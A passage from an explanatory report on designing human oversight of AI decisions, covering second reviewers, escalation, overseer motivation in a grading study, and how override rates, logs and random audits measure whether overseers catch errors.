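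Rotation can also mean limiting how long a person holds the role. EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit the terms of auditors and review panels, to keep them from siding with the provider or their own institution. The proposal is based on democratic theory, in which institutions earn trust by assuming that officials may be biased, and not on measurements of error detection. One drawback is that a reviewer who has spent two years learning how a system behaves takes that knowledge with them when they leave. Written notes on past disagreements would preserve some of it.

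### Second reviewers and escalation

A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. If their judgements are independent and either can flag an output, together they catch 84% of the errors and wrongly flag nearly 10% of the correct outputs. But if the second reviewer assumes that the first has checked properly, and catches only 20% of what the first missed, the pair catches 68%, just eight percentage points more than one reviewer alone.

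Two reviewers are more likely to judge independently if neither knows what the other decided. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel arrangement from a sequential one, in which the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first's decision. The sequential arrangement suits decisions where there is time for reflection. Naming two overseers can also make each feel less responsible. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their oversight template to a hiring process with two designated overseers. This was a planning exercise, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

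In one situation, remote identification from biometric data such as a face, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and they err independently, only 4% will get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because two people looking at the same blurred picture of a lookalike will often make the same mistake. Lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match may do the most harm in those areas.

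Escalation means passing a problem to someone who can act on more than one case. In an example by Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects a single report, a clinical safety officer looks for a pattern across reports, and a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected type of scan. Without a way to escalate, 50 overseers could each do their job by correcting the same error once a month, and the system would keep producing it.

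### Twenty minutes for 82 answers

Overseers also have to stay motivated. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 people who had graded student tests in psychology or computer science. An AI system had graded 41 answers to each of two questions. The researchers told participants that university rules required a person to check the grades, and gave them 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

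Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. This takes longer than grading without the AI because it adds the comparison. They soon found they could not finish, and described feeling frustrated, unsupported, bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had made them slip back into their old exam-grading habits.

Participants then thought of ways to check less. Some would concentrate on answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others would look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, or pick the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. These strategies catch different errors. Someone who looks only for wrongly failed students will miss marks the AI should not have given, and the easiest answers probably contain the fewest errors. The participant who tried to save students from failing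 had a better experience than the rest of their group, while one who looked for undeserved full marks felt bad about taking points away. People may therefore drift towards checks that feel kind, even if the organisation needs different ones.

The researchers interpreted the results with the SMART model, which organisational psychologists use to describe what makes work motivating and sustainable. It has five parts:

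| Part of the model | What happened in the grading task | What participants or researchers suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation: varied work that uses several skills | Rechecking simple answers was boring and tiring | Show unusual and borderline answers in a separate area |
| Mastery: knowing what the job is and how well one does it | Participants were unsure whether to grade or oversee, and did not know the AI's weak points | Show how certain the AI is on each exercise, and the effect of each correction |
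| Agency: control over when and how to work | Participants could choose their method, but nobody had defined the limits of their role | Let overseers sort and select answers within a clearly defined role |
| Relations: contact with colleagues and the people affected | The task offered little contact with anyone | Share odd answers with colleagues and add comments for students |
| Tolerable demands: a manageable load without conflicting duties | Participants tried to check everything, and some would have continued in their free time | Set smaller goals, show progress and remind people to stop |

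The suggestions can conflict with one another and with accuracy. Two groups removed the button for accepting each test because it encouraged people to regrade everything. This also prevents people from pressing "accept" out of habit, but the organisation loses its record of which answers someone looked at. Some participants wanted the AI to appear as a friendly colleague, which the researchers warn could increase bias. Starting with the AI's lowest-confidence answers makes people feel needed, but will miss its high-confidence mistakes.

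The workshops collected experiences and ideas from 12 people but did not test whether the redesigned screens help anyone catch more errors, so they are better evidence of why people dislike the job than of how to help them do it well.

### Supervising work one used to do

Some of the graders' discomfort may come from a loss of professional identity, the sense of self that comes from practising an occupation. This is separate from loss of skill, since a lecturer who supervises an AI grader for a month could still grade as well as before but no longer feel much like a teacher.

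This loss could harm oversight in two ways. Experts who miss the work may redo it all, as the participants did, and run out of time. Others may stop caring about decisions that no longer feel like theirs and approve whatever they are given. The Cigna doctors were in an extreme version of the second position, since their signatures appeared on medical decisions that, according to former employees, were made without their medical judgement.

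Some participants hoped that supervising would save them time and energy, and one felt less lonely and safer in their decisions because they could share responsibility for the outcome. The evidence is only suggestive, because twenty minutes is too short to reveal much about an identity that people build over years. An employer could reduce the risk by leaving some cases entirely to the expert, which would also keep their skills in use. It could also tell experts what their corrections achieved, such as how many students passed as a result.

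### Does the oversight work?

An organisation that has made these choices still needs to find out whether its overseers catch errors. An organisational chart shows only who has the job, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to one as proof of oversight and assume that is enough.

Counting overrides seems more informative. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises companies to record and analyse them, which is useful for finding out where people and the system disagree. But the count has the same weakness as the approval rate for permission prompts, because it mixes three things:

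override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × FA

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, H the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time. An office that catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs has an override rate of about 5%. So does an office that catches only 20% of errors and wrongly overrides 4.2% of correct outputs. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That figure fits either office.

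A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because it is difficult to tell skilled delegation from drift. If managers set a minimum rate in response, overseers can meet it by overruling a few harmless outputs.

Audit logs have a different weakness, because they record when someone pressed a button but not what they considered. Cigna's records were damaging because 1.2 seconds is too short for any review. A log can therefore prove that a review was too quick, but an overseer who opens a case, answers an email and returns to press "approve" will look thorough. Complaints can also mislead by undercounting errors. If only 5% of people with a wrong decision appeal, each successful appeal represents about 20 errors.

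A better method is to have independent people judge a random sample of finished cases again, with enough time and without seeing the first decision. The sample has to include cases the overseers accepted as well as cases they overruled. Suppose overseers handled 10,000 outputs, accepted 9,500 and overruled 500:

| | Accepted | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 9,500 | 500 |
| Cases audited | 300 | 100 |
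| AI output wrong, in the audit | 6 | 40 |
| AI output wrong, estimated in total | 190 | 200 |

The overseers caught about 200 of 390 errors, a hit rate of 51%, and overruled about 300 of 9,610 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 3%. The hit rate is a rough estimate, because six errors in 300 cases could easily arise from a true rate between 0.7% and 4.3%, which would mean a hit rate between about 74% and 33%. Even so, the audit is far more informative than the 5% override rate.

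Detecting rare errors requires large samples. If an audit of n accepted cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. A clean audit of 300 cases rules out an error rate much above 1%, and ruling out 0.1% takes 3,000. Using seeded errors takes less work when real ones are this rare. EDPS also suggests short "awareness checkpoints", such as a question about a scenario or a simulated anomaly, to check whether overseers are still following what the system does. None of these methods works well where people disagree about the right answer. In those cases, an audit can show only how often careful reviewers agree.

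### From approving actions to setting limits

An organisation with too few reviewers could stop asking them to approve every action, and instead set limits in advance on what the system may do and audit a sample of its work. If the three reviewers with 600 cases a day spend 1.8 minutes on each case, they might catch 20% of all errors. If they instead spend 6 minutes on each of 180 randomly chosen cases and catch 80% of the errors in those, they catch 24% of the total, which is only slightly better. The gain comes from choosing the riskiest cases and using what they find to correct the system, which then makes fewer errors in the cases nobody reads.

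Audits are good at finding frequent faults, while fixed limits can prevent rare disasters that someone has foreseen. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a year and people audit a random 1,000 of them. A fault that affects 2% of actions will appear in the sample about 20 times, and someone will probably notice it. A single disastrous action has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and the auditor would find it after the damage. A fixed limit, such as a block on deleting customer records, stops every attempt of that kind without needing anyone's attention, but a disaster that nobody foresaw could get past both the limit and the audit.

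Requiring approval for each action might have stopped that disaster, but the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that it often would not. For a few irreversible actions, such as large payments, an organisation can keep individual approval and give the reviewer enough time and information to judge each one.

EDPS warns that when overseers check only a sample of decisions, people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for a small group. If the group makes up 1% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. An error rate of 20% in that group would produce about two errors in the sample, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance. EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups and more checking where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling also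 leaves most cases without an overseer who knows them and can explain the decision to the person affected.

The AI Act seems to allow such a change. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override any output but, except for biometric identification, does not expressly require them to look at each one. Other laws may be stricter. In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds.

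Cigna's list was already a set of limits fixed in advance, with a doctor's signature added to each result. An insurer could be more open about this by naming the people who wrote the list as responsible for it, and could pay doctors to read a few hundred randomly chosen files in full each month. The doctors would probably find more mistakes in the list this way than they did by signing 300,000 results. But a patient like van Terheyden, who was billed $350 for a test that turned out to be necessary, would probably not be in the sample and would still have to appeal.
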